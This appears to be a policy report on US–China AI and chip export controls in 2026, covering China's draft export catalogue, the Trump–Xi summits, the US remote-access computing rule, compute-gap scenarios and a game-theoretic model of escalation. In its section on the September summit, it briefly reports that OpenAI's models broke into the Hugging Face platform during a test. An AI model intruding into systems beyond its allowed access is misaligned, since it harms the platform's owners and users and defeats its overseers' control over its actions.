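MOFCOM's spokesperson called the revision routine work that targets no particular country, region or entity. The ministries have revised the catalogue many times since 2001, and this draft also covers solar cells and gene therapies, which have little to do with American AI. The tests for models don't depend on the buyer's country.

But the draft does favour members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. The spokesperson promised them more help with technology exports needed for training, sharing technology and writing common rules. Other governments would not get this help, even if they wanted the same model for the same purpose. The ministries have not said how large the advantage would be, and members may gain little as long as the best Chinese models are free to download.

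Chinese commentators are also less guarded than the ministry about whom the controls target. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan complained that "certain countries" hold back Chinese research while forcing China to hand over technology. Cui said a regularly updated catalogue would stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" the most advanced work. Nanfengchuang went further and described the list as a bargaining chip in international talks on AI.

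Cui was most likely complaining about the United States, but the draft would have little effect on American users of Chinese AI. They could keep paying for API access and downloading published weights. An American company would have to deal with MOFCOM if it wanted to buy a Chinese laboratory or license the laboratory's unpublished weights. So would a friendly government that wanted to run a closed Chinese model on its own servers.

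## The November 2026 computing rule and the Trump–Xi talks

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. At the Washington summit in September they agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of AI and contact each other about serious incidents. But both governments kept adding controls. China published its draft export list three weeks after the Washington summit. On 19 November, the day the two men met in Shenzhen, a US rule took effect that limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent on American chips abroad.

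### The September summit in Washington

The presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". It was unclear which incidents would justify a call, or what each government would have to tell the other.

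Such a channel could help after an accident. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the Hugging Face platform during a test. If an American model did the same to a Chinese bank, Washington could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But Chinese officials mostly fear that US agencies will deliberately use Mythos against China, and no intelligence service would disclose such an operation over a hotline.

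The two governments described the results differently. The White House published its account in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry published a single page with few details, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Both governments confirmed the incident channel. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. ABC News mentions no such agreement in its summary of the Chinese statement. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" only for AI far more capable than any human, but under an executive order, US agencies now use "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI, so the planned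 "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is about AI in general.

The two presidents also seem to see the danger differently. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said in Washington that AI must develop under human control.

Export controls were on the agenda, but the published results are about China's controls. The White House wanted Chinese shipments of rare earths, metals used to make chips and cars, to return to "appropriate levels". It also welcomed new Chinese controls on two chemicals used to make fentanyl. ABC News lists no promise from either side about American chips or access to AI models. The presidents may have discussed both in private.

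They also extended their trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. Each side had suspended some of its export controls under the truce, which dates from late 2025. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said in Ganglani's *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (2026) that the dispute had since moved from tariffs towards export controls.

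### How Chinese companies rented American chips

Since November 2023, sellers have needed a US licence to supply advanced AI chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a data centre in another country. BIS, the export-control bureau, repeated this in guidance on 31 May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had not changed the requirement.

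Chinese companies could still rent the chips. A Malaysian company, for example, could buy Nvidia servers and keep them in its own building. A Chinese developer could then send its code and data to the servers over the internet, train a model on them and copy the weights back to China. The chips never entered China or belonged to a Chinese company, so the licence requirement did not apply.

The new rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes this gap by controlling the supply of chips. Suppliers now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS therefore doesn't have to argue that using a computer over the internet is an export, which was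 the weakest point in Howard Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic. It also didn't have to wait for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act.

Chips already abroad are a harder legal problem. The owner of a data centre may have bought them lawfully and only later taken on a Chinese customer. BIS requires a licence for that change of use too, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's statements about the legal status of existing data centres are contestable.

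Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The threat should work on any owner that hopes to buy newer American chips, but less well on one that already has all the chips it needs.

### How much computing a company can still rent

BIS set the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance. To calculate a chip's score, engineers multiply the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200, the best chip that Chinese companies may buy with a licence, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

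990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is enough to train a model, but slowly. Chips rarely reach their top speed in a large training run. At 40% of top speed, 760 H200s would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. Moonshot's Kimi K2 took an estimated 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so these chips could train a similar model in a little under four months. A model at the 10^26 threshold in China's draft export list would take them more than ten years.

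The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of data centres that share work over a network as if they were one. A developer could rent several smaller clusters from unconnected companies, but it would struggle to train one large model on them, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. It could much more easily spread a finished model's users across separate clusters, each running its own copy. The limit is therefore likely to restrict training models more than using them.

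BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos on a social network. Without the exemption, the rule would have disrupted the ordinary foreign business of companies like ByteDance and Alibaba. But the exemption could be hard to enforce, because a customer can run a recommender system and train a language model on the same chips on the same day. A data-centre owner would have to monitor its customers' work closely to notice the change.

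Officials will judge applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. The rule will work as a ban if they refuse most applications, but if they approve most, it will mainly give Washington a list of who rents what computing power.

### Five countries and the chip factories

Exporters now also generally need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS sees an unusually high risk that chips will be diverted from these countries. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatened import restrictions and a lower standing in the export-control system for governments that tolerate evasion.

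Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence if the exporter files reports. For example, Microsoft could fill its own data centre in Malaysia with Nvidia chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply for one. This makes some sense for security, because US officials can question and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in five growing markets.

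The rule also affects the factories that make chips for Chinese designers and the companies that package finished chips. Under an earlier regulation, these businesses must presume that an advanced processor from a designer without US approval is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now given them fewer ways to do so, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. China's draft export list had made it easier for designers to use foreign factories, but some of those factories may now have to turn down their orders.

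### Megaspeed and the timing of the rule

On 23 November the Commerce Department announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, rents out computing power for AI training and was one of Nvidia's largest customers. Sellers now need a licence to supply the seven companies with anything covered by US export rules, and officials will refuse applications by default.

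The department cited a significant risk that the companies would be involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department did not say any diversion had taken place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of the company, Faisal reports in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (2026). Citing Reuters, Faisal also reports that these were the first additions to the list since October 2025. By then, Washington had publicly accused six Chinese developers of copying American models, but the companies it listed were suspected of supplying chips.

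The listing could have come much earlier. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. Commerce then held up the listing for months, although Bessent and others wanted it to act. In November, leaks revealed a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive whom reports described as a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Trump's advisers Elon Musk and David Sacks have questioned the spying claim. Huang resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later, hours before Commerce announced the listing.

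The scandal probably explains why the computing rule came out just before Trump met Xi. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule on 15 November and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, had written it. Agencies rarely credit others with their own regulations, and Rhodium Group describes this as Bessent taking over Commerce's work. The Democrats had also just won control of Congress and were likely to investigate how chips reached China. The administration may also have wanted a stronger position in Shenzhen, but it had good domestic reasons to act that week.

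### Why a limit on computing is a limit on models

The June order restricted who could use two American models. The November rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to train their own models and does not change foreigners' access to the two American ones. BIS says it wants to hinder Chinese companies' efforts to train advanced models on American chips, because such models could help with weapons design, cyberattacks, disinformation and the theft of algorithms.

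A developer short of computing power can train a smaller model, train it for less time or run fewer experiments first. Researchers test many ideas on small models before they risk months of work on a large one, so a company with fewer chips also learns more slowly. After release, the company must also use its chips to answer customers' questions, which leaves fewer for training.

The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented American chips. This is a worst case, since Moonshot might get licences through its suppliers, switch to Chinese chips or use rented clusters below the limit. But some slowdown is plausible, because most Chinese developers have far fewer chips than their American competitors and can't easily replace the ones they rent.

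The rule won't affect models that already exist. Anyone can still download and run Kimi K3, and Moonshot can keep the weights of any model it has trained on rented chips. Officials will therefore need to see at least one generation of new models to judge whether the rule works. Even then, they will have to separate its effects from those of American companies' defences against distillation, which took effect in the same months.

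### The case for tighter controls

In Washington, the debate about computing has become a debate about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. AI laboratories already use models to write code and improve their chips' performance. Full recursive self-improvement would mean that models design and train their successors without human help. Rhodium Group thinks this is not yet possible but may not be far off.

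Anthropic and others who favour strict controls think the first country to get there could gain a decisive lead, perhaps within months. The United States has far more chips than China today, so they want the country to use that advantage while it lasts.

They also argue that if self-improving AI is as dangerous as Anthropic believes, developers should slow down and test their models more carefully. An American company that slows down alone could lose its lead to a Chinese one that doesn't. On this view, a larger lead in computing would let the American company slow down with less risk of being overtaken. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

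A lead over China gives American companies time, but the November rule doesn't require them to use it for safety. Anthropic also has to compete with OpenAI and Google, which the rule doesn't slow down. The safety argument is therefore incomplete without some limit on American developers too.

### The case against

Jensen Huang and other critics think self-improvement will be another step in ordinary technical progress. They argue that controls push China to build its own chips sooner, while Chinese companies that use American chips stay dependent on the United States. Huang has a financial interest because his company sells those chips, but others who don't sell chips share some of his doubts.

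In *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, Khalid (2026) says China's chip-making equipment industry is far more mature than seemed plausible a few years ago. Huawei is building factories in Shenzhen that could start commercial production of 7-nanometre chips this year. That is real progress, though the leading foreign chipmakers reached this level in the late 2010s. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead, and wants Washington to combine narrower restrictions with steady investment in domestic research.

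Sales so far give little support to the claim that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on them. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing sales of the H200 to China case by case. By November, Bessent saw few Chinese orders and attributed this to China's efforts to develop its own chips. If Beijing is already turning down American chips that it could buy, a stricter policy can't be the main reason for its push for self-reliance.

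The critics' argument about renting is stronger. Chinese developers clearly wanted American computing power and were willing to go abroad for it. If they rented it from Amazon or Microsoft, those companies could monitor its use and cut it off on government orders. Washington has no such control over chips sold to Chinese companies. A ban could also send these customers to Huawei.

### What Rhodium's scenarios imply

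Rhodium Group estimated the computing gap between the United States and China under two American policies. It defined the gap as the computing capacity installed in the United States divided by all the capacity available to Chinese firms, whether at home or rented. In the first scenario, Trump bargains with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the second, Washington strictly enforces its limits on renting, stops chip smuggling and ends H200 sales to China. Rhodium modeled each scenario with and without a successful expansion of China's own chip production.

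| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining and supervised renting | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group says strict enforcement would double the gap from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. Since the gap also reaches 7 times in the bargaining scenario, the better comparison for that year is 12 times against 7.

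The range for 2030 is much wider, and most of it depends on how fast Chinese factories grow. If American policy has little effect on that growth, strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead than bargaining does: 17 times rather than 5 if growth is slow, and 5 times rather than 3 if it is fast. Huang argues that strict enforcement makes the factories grow faster. If he is completely right, so that strict enforcement leads to fast growth and bargaining to slow growth, the gap in 2030 would be 5 times under both policies. On these estimates, strict enforcement never leaves the United States with a smaller lead than bargaining does.

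That doesn't settle the policy question. American companies would lose Chinese revenue, and China could retaliate, as it did with rare earths in 2025. Under the bargaining policy, American companies would also control some of the computing power counted as available to China and could switch it off in a crisis. And more chips don't translate directly into better models. For years, Chinese developers had far less computing power than American ones, yet Epoch AI estimated that their models trailed by only about seven months on average.

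Rhodium Group thinks Trump will probably move back and forth between the two scenarios, partly because he fears Chinese retaliation and partly because advisers gain and lose influence with him. China would then keep building its own industry, and the United States would gain neither the larger lead nor the leverage over Chinese customers. In both scenarios Washington first has to stop smuggling and unregulated renting, so supporters of either policy have reason to want much of the November rule.

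### The Shenzhen meeting

On 17 November a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" with the computing rule. But when Trump arrived the next day, Xi met him at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Beijing evidently didn't want the rule to spoil the visit.

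The presidents talked for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In his opening remarks, Trump praised their "very special relationship" and said he would ask China to buy more from American farmers. Xi spoke of managing differences. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was a much easier subject than AI or chips and might help build trust. The meeting did not resolve the dispute over chip controls.

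The main news on AI came the following day, when Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters article, reports the interview but includes no Chinese confirmation. The agreement Bessent described is broader than the one Xi had already reached with President Biden in 2024, which was that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

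It is hard to tell how much broader, because Bessent gave more than one version. He first said humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and then that no "major" military operation should begin without a human. Only the first clearly covers a drone choosing a single target. He also didn't say whether a cyberattack counts as a major operation. Cyberattacks are the use of AI that most alarms both governments, and an AI agent can carry out much of an attack after a human approves its start.

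Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the military agreement. He argued that American labs had to stay ahead because people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. In the interview as Reuters reported it, he did not mention the AI dialogue that the two governments had promised to hold by November.

### Before the Miami summit

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have to decide whether to extend the trade truce and whether to approve tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. A joint Board of Trade has been working on the cuts and held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Kennedy expects the two sides may negotiate right up to the 10 January deadline.

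After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent said that the H200 would remain the best chip China could buy, that the new rule had limited remote access, and that the United States wanted to reduce its risks without cutting economic ties. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January, so it could still change the threshold or the exemptions before the February deadline for existing data centres.

Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which is advancing as part of the annual defence bill and would require ways to check where exported AI chips are. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that this route has prevented a proper debate, and warns that the measure would create an "attack surface", a new point at which hackers could try to get in. On 3 December, The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were still seeking Trump's approval before moving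 ahead with stricter chip controls.

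## How one side's controls lead to the other's

There is little direct evidence that the 2026 restrictions were retaliatory, although their sequence looks like retaliation. China published its draft export list four months after the US order against Anthropic, and the US computing rule followed a month later. When news emerged in July that Beijing was discussing limits on foreign access, Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* that such limits would "mirror recent moves in Washington". But the two governments can take similar steps without responding to each other, for example because both are reacting to the same technology. The best-documented example of retaliation is an exchange over company ownership and rare earths in the autumn of 2025.

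### The cases side by side

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they controlled | Stated reason | Link to the other side's earlier act | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to September | Anthropic, then US agencies | copying of models through false accounts | theft of American work | Chinese companies' conduct, not a Chinese control | no, but no new export control followed |
| 7 April | Anthropic | all use of Mythos Preview | the model's hacking skill | none | partly; more organisations gained access |
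| 27 April | China's planning agency | Meta's ownership of Manus | none given | Meta's purchase, not a US control | no |
| 12 June | US Commerce Department | foreigners' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | diversion to foreign military intelligence | no Chinese control | yes, after 18 days |
| 13 September | China's security minister | nothing; a public warning | danger to Chinese networks | names Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber | does not apply |
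| 16 October | two Chinese ministries | transfer of large models abroad | national security | none named | still a draft; registration in force |
| 16 November (in force from 19 November) | US Commerce Department | computing power rented to Chinese companies | Chinese training of advanced models | no Chinese control | no |

Neither government described any of these controls as a response to the other's. This is only weak evidence that they weren't retaliation, because a ministry can defend a routine measure more easily than a retaliatory one. Chen Yixin's September article comes closest to an open response, but he objected to what American models can do, not to American limits on who may use them.

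The dates given for work on the October draft are too vague to show whether Howard Lutnick's 12 June letter to Anthropic prompted the work or arrived after it had started. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* says the closed-door talks in Beijing began in June. Yuyuan Tantian, a state-linked account, says only that work on the draft started in the first half of the year.

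People close to the Chinese government wanted a stricter, more systematic catalogue of restricted technologies before Washington had cut anyone off from a model. In March, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, researchers at four government-affiliated institutes published a study on how China should choose technologies to restrict. They called the management of the existing catalogue "weak" and proposed tests modelled on American practice, according to Trivium China's *China is rethinking its industrial technology export controls*. The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) quotes one researcher as calling the work "only an academic-level exploration".

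Two other facts make it less likely that China was simply retaliating. Lutnick withdrew his order on 30 June, but China went on with its plans and published the draft in October. In its long defence of the draft, Yuyuan Tantian criticises the AI Diffusion Rule and Dario Amodei's idea of an alliance of democracies that would control the AI supply chain, but never mentions the June letter. That article would have been the obvious place for Beijing to present the draft as an answer to the letter. However, Lutnick kept the power to reimpose his order, so Chinese officials may have wanted a similar power in reserve.

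Chinese controls don't explain the American measures either. Lutnick acted on Amazon's report about a weakness in Fable 5, and the November rule closed a gap in older chip controls during a scandal over Nvidia.

### Are models now strategic infrastructure?

A state treats a technology as strategic infrastructure if it decides who may use or hold the technology, restricts access to its inputs, and ties it to defence or critical systems. The United States restricts access to the inputs for AI models by licensing advanced chips and, now, by limiting how much computing power Chinese companies can rent. It has also tied the models to defence and critical systems. The NSA uses Mythos, and officials help choose which organisations may use the model's most capable form to test power grids and bank transfers.

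Washington has been less consistent about deciding who may use a model. For 18 days in June, the Commerce Department decided this directly. Since then, the government has relied on requests and voluntary reviews. Companies have mostly complied, but no published rule requires them to.

China has few advanced chips to withhold, but foreigners want its engineers and start-ups, so it restricts access to those instead. It stopped the Manus sale, regulated investment abroad and reportedly made some staff ask permission to travel. The October draft would extend the controls to chip designs and the know-how for large computing clusters. It would also give the state a say over who may hold a large Chinese model and ban exports of AI agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. Until the ministries adopt the draft, exporters only have to register.

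Both states therefore treat models more like strategic infrastructure than they did at the end of 2025, though neither does so fully. The US government has used its power over access without a written rule, while China has written most of a rule but has not publicly refused anyone a licence under it.

### Controlling use and controlling possession

Lutnick's letter controlled the use of models whose weights never left Anthropic's computers, whereas China's draft would require a licence for handing over a model's weights but not for API use.

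Much of the difference between US and Chinese controls comes from how each country's companies release their models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their best models but keep the weights private. A ban on exporting those weights would affect few of their customers, so an official who wants to keep Fable 5 from a foreign spy has to restrict its use. Many Chinese companies publish their weights. If Beijing barred foreigners from DeepSeek's API, they could still download the model and run it elsewhere, so DeepSeek would lose revenue without the ban keeping the model from them.

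The two governments also have different fears. Washington feared that someone would use a model to break into computers, which may take only a few good answers. Beijing worries more about losing technology, engineers and companies, none of which it loses when a customer sends questions to a Chinese model. According to a July report summarised in OODA Loop's *China Weighs Tighter Export Controls on AI Models and Chips*, Chinese officials wanted to slow foreign acquisition of advanced technology and were discussing limits on downloads of weights, but would let customers abroad keep using the models.

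A control on use also costs companies much more. Anthropic lost all sales of its two newest models for more than two weeks, while a Chinese company with an automatic licence would lose little. This is one reason to expect the Chinese control to last longer than the American one did.

Each country's approach can change. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 did roughly what China now proposes. Washington turned to controlling the use of models after American companies had built some whose answers were themselves dangerous. China would probably do the same if one of its laboratories trained a model that could hack as well as Mythos, especially if no foreign model could match it.

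### Why controls might spread

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis, is the classic account of how fear spreads between states. A state that arms only to protect itself can make its neighbours less safe, so they arm too, and all of them may end up worse off even though none wanted a conflict. Jervis argued that the danger is greatest when attacking is easier than defending and states cannot tell their neighbours' defensive preparations from offensive ones.

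AI that finds software flaws comes close to this worst case. The same search can be used to fix software or to attack it, and maintainers are slow to patch. Project Glasswing made its members safer, but Chinese officials saw a tool that the NSA could use against them. That fear would normally lead a country to build a similar tool and repair its own systems, as 360 tried to do. Restricting exports of Chinese models doesn't protect a Chinese bank from Mythos. The security dilemma therefore explains 360's products, and the sanctions that officials reportedly drafted, better than it explains the October list.

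Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), base their argument on dependence rather than fear. Global networks tend to run through a few central points, and a state with legal power over one of them can watch what passes through it or cut others off. One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange payments. The United States used SWIFT's data to track terrorists' money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

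One theory is that states restrict what others can't easily get elsewhere, and the targets look for substitutes. Access to an American company's API can be restricted this way, as foreign users of Fable 5 learned in June. So can advanced chips and, in China's case, rare earths. The theory fits the November rule and Europe's calls for AI of its own. It fits China's draft poorly, because a foreigner who can't use one Chinese model has many others to choose from. The March study proposed restricting a technology only if China leads the world in it and buyers lack a good substitute. A model that ranks tenth in the world would meet neither condition.

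Governments also copy each other's legal tools, which can explain the form of a control but not why a government wants one. Geopolitechs' *China's New Export Control Regulations* likens China's 2024 rules on dual-use goods to the American Export Administration Regulations. In an essay translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, the trade scholar Cui Fan says that China learned from the American system while responding to it. The draft's threshold of 10^26 operations may also be copied from the AI Diffusion Rule, though President Biden had used the same number in a 2023 executive order and it had become something of a default.

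One such reason is bargaining. A control that exists only to be traded away should hurt the other side, appear around the time of talks and end with a deal. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes several measures both countries took in the spring of 2025 as "merely bargaining chips". China's AI draft appeared between two summits, and PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) noted that the two governments were making progress in their AI talks at the time. But the draft would do Americans little harm, and neither side reported discussing it in Shenzhen, so it would be of little use in bargaining.

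Other controls came more from domestic politics. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was the background to the June order, and the November rule came just after the Nvidia scandal and the Democrats' election victory. Chinese politics is harder to observe, but companies probably had some influence, because the published draft was milder than what officials had reportedly discussed in July.

Controls can also grow without any push from a rival. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws lessons from CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's controls expanded over time, which weakened enforcement and tempted members to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo argues that American chip controls have widened similarly since 2022, from a narrow set of critical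 technologies to large parts of the industry. Officials wrote the November rule, for example, to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips that earlier rules had stopped them from buying.

Several kinds of evidence could distinguish these explanations. If a control is retaliation, officials should start or speed up work on it after the rival acts, and relax it when the rival relaxes its own. If officials are acting out of fear, they should also be producing threat assessments and spending on defence. Copied rules share definitions and thresholds even when their targets differ. If domestic politics is the cause, the timing should follow elections, scandals or fights between agencies.

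China's choice of law also makes retaliation a less likely motive for the AI draft. The draft belongs to the technology catalogue, and Trivium China points out that the catalogue is mostly routine industrial policy, while Beijing has used its dual-use controls to retaliate against Washington. The distinction isn't perfect, since China used the catalogue to gain a say in the TikTok sale in 2020.

After the November rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, the ministry could easily have retaliated by letting its suspension of limits on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States expire, but it extended the suspension by two months (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item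 export control on strategic metals* (2026)). Beijing may still respond later, but it evidently valued the trade truce more than a quick reply.

On the evidence so far, domestic politics and efforts to close loopholes explain most of the American measures, while industrial policy, along with some copying of American controls, explains most of the Chinese ones. Each country's fear of the other made all of these measures easier to justify.

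### An illustrative game

A simple game with invented numbers shows why the order of events can mislead. Two states each decide whether to open their AI models to the other or restrict them. A state that opens its models earns revenue *m* but bears a security cost *c*, while a state that restricts them has neither. Either way, a state gains *b* if its rival opens.

The table gives one state's payoff when *m* is 2 and *b* is 4, first with a fixed security cost and then with a security cost that rises when the rival restricts access.

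| What the two states do | Cost always 3 | Cost 1.5, or 2.5 if the rival restricts |
|---|---|---|
| both open | 2 − 3 + 4 = 3 | 2 − 1.5 + 4 = 4.5 |
| this state restricts, the rival opens | 4 | 4 |
| this state opens, the rival restricts | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| both restrict | 0 | 0 |

With a fixed cost of 3, each state does better by restricting, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival stays open, and 0 instead of −1 if the rival restricts. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states restrict and get 0, although both would get 3 if they stayed open. Each would restrict regardless of the other, so if one restricts in June and the other in October, the first has not provoked the second, even if it looks that way to an observer.

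With the variable cost, a state does better by opening if its rival opens (4.5 against 4) and by restricting if its rival restricts (0 against −0.5). Mutual openness and mutual restriction are therefore both stable. If one state restricts for any reason, even a domestic scandal, the other does best to restrict too, and then neither gains by reopening alone. Only this version describes true escalation, because one state's action changes what the other wants to do. Game theorists call it a stag hunt, and Jervis used both it and the prisoner's dilemma.

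The security cost could rise in this way if China published its weights while the United States kept its models from China. American agencies could then study Chinese models for weaknesses, but Chinese defenders could not study American ones. In general, escalation occurs only if the revenue *m* lies between the lower and the higher security cost. The value of the rival's openness, *b*, affects how much both states lose when they restrict, but not either state's choice.

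In a stag hunt with these numbers, a state should stay open if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. A government can therefore achieve a lot by reassuring its rival, or by reversing a mistake before the rival responds, as Washington may have done on 30 June. Reassurance doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where the two states need an enforceable agreement.

The game leaves out differences in how strict the controls are and in what each country restricts. American chip policy looks more like the prisoner's dilemma, because Washington has tightened it whether or not China was exporting its own technology freely. Access to ordinary models may be closer to the stag hunt, since companies on both sides earn a lot from foreign customers.

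### The rare-earth exchange of 2025

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions on its listed companies to any company at least half owned by them. Cui Fan estimates that this affiliates rule raised the number of restricted Chinese companies from just over 1,100 to many thousands.

China replied ten days later, on 9 October, when its commerce ministry announced controls on five more rare earths, on equipment for processing them and on battery materials. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) explains that some goods made outside China would also need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. China also added its own version of the 50% ownership rule. A ministry spokesman gave the American rule as one reason for the controls, along with the risk of diversion.

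Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods and controls on "critical software". He and Xi then met in South Korea, and in November each government suspended its new controls for a year.

This exchange looks more like retaliation than the 2026 cases do. China replied within days, cited the US affiliates rule as a reason and copied one of its main features. The two governments also suspended their measures together. But China had been preparing for much longer. A US official told the Financial Times that nobody could write such complicated rules in two weeks. Cui Fan concedes this, and traces the plan to apply Chinese law abroad to a 2019 Communist Party decision, a 2020 law and a December 2024 regulation. So the affiliates rule probably didn't cause China to develop these powers, but it explains why China used them when it did.

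Cui calls the Chinese measures reciprocal. By his count, China's 50% rule affected the affiliates of only a few dozen American organisations. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations called the measures an escalation and argued that an equal American step would be to require a licence for every sale, anywhere, of a chip made with US technology. Cui is right that Washington had used each of these legal tools first, but a reply that copies the other side's methods can still do more damage. Doshi has the better argument about potential reach, because magnets containing some Chinese material are in cars and aircraft all over the world.

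The suspensions are still in force but are due to end soon. The Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended the affiliates rule until 10 January 2027. China has extended its pause on the October controls to the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It has also extended by two months its suspension of a ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026).

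The truce never covered seven other rare earths that China began to control in April 2025. China still requires licences for them, Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes. They include dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for the strong magnets in electric cars and missiles. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce, but neither government has published an extension beyond January.

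### Why AI controls may be harder to trade away

The United States and China have already bargained over some AI controls. In June 2025, according to CSIS, China agreed to license rare earths, and in return the United States lifted new restrictions and allowed sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip weaker than the H200. Until then, Cui Fan writes, Washington had insisted that export controls were a security matter and not open to negotiation. It is evidently willing to negotiate over controls on chips, at least.

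Controls on model weights are harder to negotiate over than controls on rare earths because suspending them can have permanent effects. If a rare-earth deal collapses, the exporter stops shipping and the buyer's stocks run down. If China relaxed its limits on weights for a year, foreign buyers would keep every model they had acquired in that time. API access is easier to trade because the provider can cut it off again, but Washington has little of it to offer. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to close their services to China, and the government would have to persuade them to reopen.

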